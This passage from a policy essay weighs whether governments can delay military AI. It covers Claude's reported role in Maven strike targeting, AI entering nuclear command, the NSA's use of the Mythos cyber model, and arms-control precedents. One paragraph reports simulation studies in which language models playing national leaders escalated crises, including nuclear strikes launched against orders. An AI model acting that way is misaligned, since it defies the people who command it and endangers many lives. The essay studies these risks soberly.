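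Claude's own contribution is much less clear. The Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Post, write that commanders used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. That may be an overstatement, because Maven contains many other models and the number of targets struck is not the number the software proposed.

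Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude was an add-on that helped Maven's other parts work together and did not directly recommend targets. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that it mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a somewhat larger role for language models. A former technology chief for Maven said the models could find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts work out what to do about them.

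These accounts differ less than they seem to. A model that summarises the reports on a building can influence whether a planner chooses to strike it, even if another program put the building on the target list. Public evidence shows that Claude was part of the process, but not how many targets would have been different without it.

The Pentagon has also credited Elon Musk's chatbot Grok with helping to deliver 2,000 strikes on Iran in 96 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*. But *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) said on 1 May that Claude had until recently been the only AI model on the classified network, which is hard to reconcile with the Grok claim if those 96 hours were the first four days of the war.

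On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people, most of them pupils. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once been part of the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their information. That is plausible, but the reported findings concern an outdated record and do not establish that Maven or Claude picked out the school. Breaking Defense notes that armies made such mistakes before they had AI.

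A government can still limit or withdraw a capability it has used in combat. On 20 March a Marine Corps officer said his service would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the whole Defense Department had stopped using Anthropic's products by November. But the Pentagon withdrew only one supplier's model and kept the capability by using others.

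Withdrawing Maven itself would be much harder. By September every American combatant command was using it, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). It had replaced as many as ten older systems, which staff could return to only if someone had kept them running. Limiting its use is more realistic, and a minister could still defer functions that Maven does not yet have, such as launching attacks that a human only monitors.

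The mine ban is the nearest precedent, because its members gave up a weapon that many armies already had. But Poland could count its mines as it dismantled them, and afterwards it had none. An army that stops using Maven for targeting still has the software, data and trained staff, so it could start again the same day.

### AI in nuclear command

Nuclear command has some properties that favour delay. It is a closed system, civilians have no use for it, and governments are slow to change a system that must not fail. If a government decided to keep AI out of nuclear command, it would probably need years to reverse the decision safely.

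AI may enter nuclear command without such a decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that a 2022 Pentagon strategy aimed to bring nuclear command and communications into a network linking all the armed services. CSIS describes Maven as a core part of the effort to build an expanded version of that network. Neither source reports that Maven handles nuclear messages, but if the systems become integrated, AI could reach nuclear command through an upgrade to ordinary software.

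Experiments with language models give governments a reason to be careful. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues in which five models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against orders. But these were general-purpose models in invented crises, and companies have since replaced most of the models, so the results are better evidence of what testers should look for than of how a purpose-built warning system would behave.

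The halt to destructive anti-satellite tests is the closest parallel, because a country that holds back benefits whatever its rival does. Keeping software out of launch decisions likewise lowers a country's own risk of starting an accidental war. But this restraint is harder to verify, because outsiders can track the debris from a destroyed satellite but can't tell which software a country's officers rely on.

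### Using a cyber model and restricting it

The same AI model can find weaknesses in a network for its owner to repair or for an attacker to exploit. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its model Mythos to about 40 organisations, saying its offensive abilities were too dangerous for wider release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had blacklisted Anthropic. Other agencies were asking whether they could have it too, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

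In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it can find and repair weaknesses, according to Freedom Bunker. The Financial Times later reported that the NSA was also using it to attack and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*.

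The June 2026 export controls, which barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, followed the same pattern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off all users because it could not check their nationality in real time. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls altogether. The controls ended after Anthropic added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had found.

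A government has good reasons both to use a model that is good at breaking into computers and to keep it from others. If others have the model, they may find and fix the weaknesses that the government's own agents were exploiting, and a rival may find weaknesses in the government's networks. Each report that a model has this ability therefore strengthens the case for using it and for restricting it.

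The people who test the models may also work closely with those who want to use them. The NSA runs the voluntary testing under Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity, according to Broadband Breakfast. Axios reports that the NSA's British counterparts say they have access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government. An alarming test result will probably delay a system only if officials doubt they can control it.

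Sweden's research on protection against nuclear weapons could likewise have helped it build them, but its scientists had no plutonium, so the government could do the defensive work and still be years from a bomb. By contrast, a team that has found a weakness in order to repair it already has much of what it needs for an attack, so a government with a cyber agent can do little more than withhold permission to attack.

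### General-purpose models

The hydrogen bomb is the best match for very capable general-purpose models, though not a close one. Truman's advisers had to judge a technology whose power had no natural limit and whose military value was uncertain, and they feared that a rival would get it first. But the American government owned the weapon, and no company would have built and sold it if Truman had refused.

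If a defence ministry declines a general-purpose model, the model stays on sale and the ministry's staff may use it at home. Valinsky reports that 1.3 million people in the Pentagon had used its AI platform by May. A ministry whose staff already use AI this widely can realistically defer only particular uses. OpenAI's principles for its Pentagon contracts include a limit of this kind, a bar on "high-stakes automated decisions".

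### What researchers make of the comparison

Most published comparisons between AI and weapons concern nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, that private companies develop it and that outsiders can hardly detect it. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful despite these differences, because it can provide concepts for thinking about rivalry, warn against approaches that failed and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

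The weapons cases fit the review's warning that a country that is behind may reject a limit that seems designed to preserve its rival's lead. The Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy for this reason. In 1970, Soviet negotiators had the same reason to refuse a freeze on testing missiles with several warheads. China could raise much the same objection to an American proposal to freeze AI while the United States was ahead.

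Hatz makes a good case for studying nuclear history, but a government that wants to copy a past success needs a case that more closely resembles its own. Congress's condition on anti-satellite tests worked partly because everyone could see a test. The same condition would not work for a cyber agent, even if the two rivalries were very similar. Her review also excluded works that propose extending existing agreements or law to AI weapons and decision support, so it covers less of the debate on those two capabilities.

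In 2022, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth proposed conditions for limiting military AI. As Hatz summarises them, both sides must want the limit, and it must be technically feasible, which includes being able to check it. Proposals of this kind focus on specific, well-defined capabilities instead of broad bans. Both sides might want a limit on AI in nuclear command, but neither could easily check it. Inspectors could count autonomous vehicles, but armies that expect jamming may not want to limit them. A limit on offensive cyber agents does badly on both conditions. A government that waits alone, as Sweden did, does not need to meet these conditions, because they apply to agreements.

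Fujimoto and Benz want to build on nuclear arms control, which they consider the fullest record of hostile great powers learning to check on each other. They acknowledge that AI differs from nuclear weapons in three ways, which they take from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison: companies lead its development, it is digital, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

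Fujimoto and Benz also describe how inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument for an AI model. They want AI researchers to help invent one, and suggest that governments begin by sharing information because it may be too early for formal limits. This is a sensible research plan, but it offers little help to a minister deciding this year whether to field a system. The arms control tradition they want to extend is also in trouble, since New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

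### Does military AI have a substitute?

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) is far more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight points and concludes that AI is harder to control on all of them. One is that AI has no substitute, which would mean that an army that gives it up cannot make up for it with something else. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

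The weapons cases partly support this argument. NATO had thousands of other nuclear weapons when Carter put off the neutron bomb, and Sweden could spend the money on aircraft and rely on American self-interest. But a substitute does not guarantee restraint. Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb even though his advisers told him that atomic bombs could answer a Soviet one.

Dasdan's claim is also much stronger for AI as a whole than for the separate capabilities in the table. The substitute for an autonomous drone is a drone with a pilot, and Steckler says every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot. The Ukrainian example therefore shows that armies cannot easily do without drones, but it does not show the same for autonomy. Jamming may make autonomy harder to do without, since AI-assisted navigation already gets several times as many drones to their targets.

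People can replace targeting software, but it takes many more of them. CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Doing without AI is easier in nuclear command, because the existing system already works without handing the decision to AI.

Cyber agents come closest to fitting Dasdan's claim. Human hackers can break into networks, but a defender facing thousands of automated attacks may be unable to hire enough people to stop them. This is a stronger reason to field defensive agents early than offensive ones. A general-purpose model has no single substitute because it does so many jobs, and an army may be able to do without it for some of them but not others.

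Also, a government that delays fielding a capability needs a substitute only during the delay. An army at peace could keep a large targeting staff for the year it takes to test new software, even if it would never pay for that staff permanently. If it had already dismissed the staff when a war began, it could not train 2,000 replacements in time.
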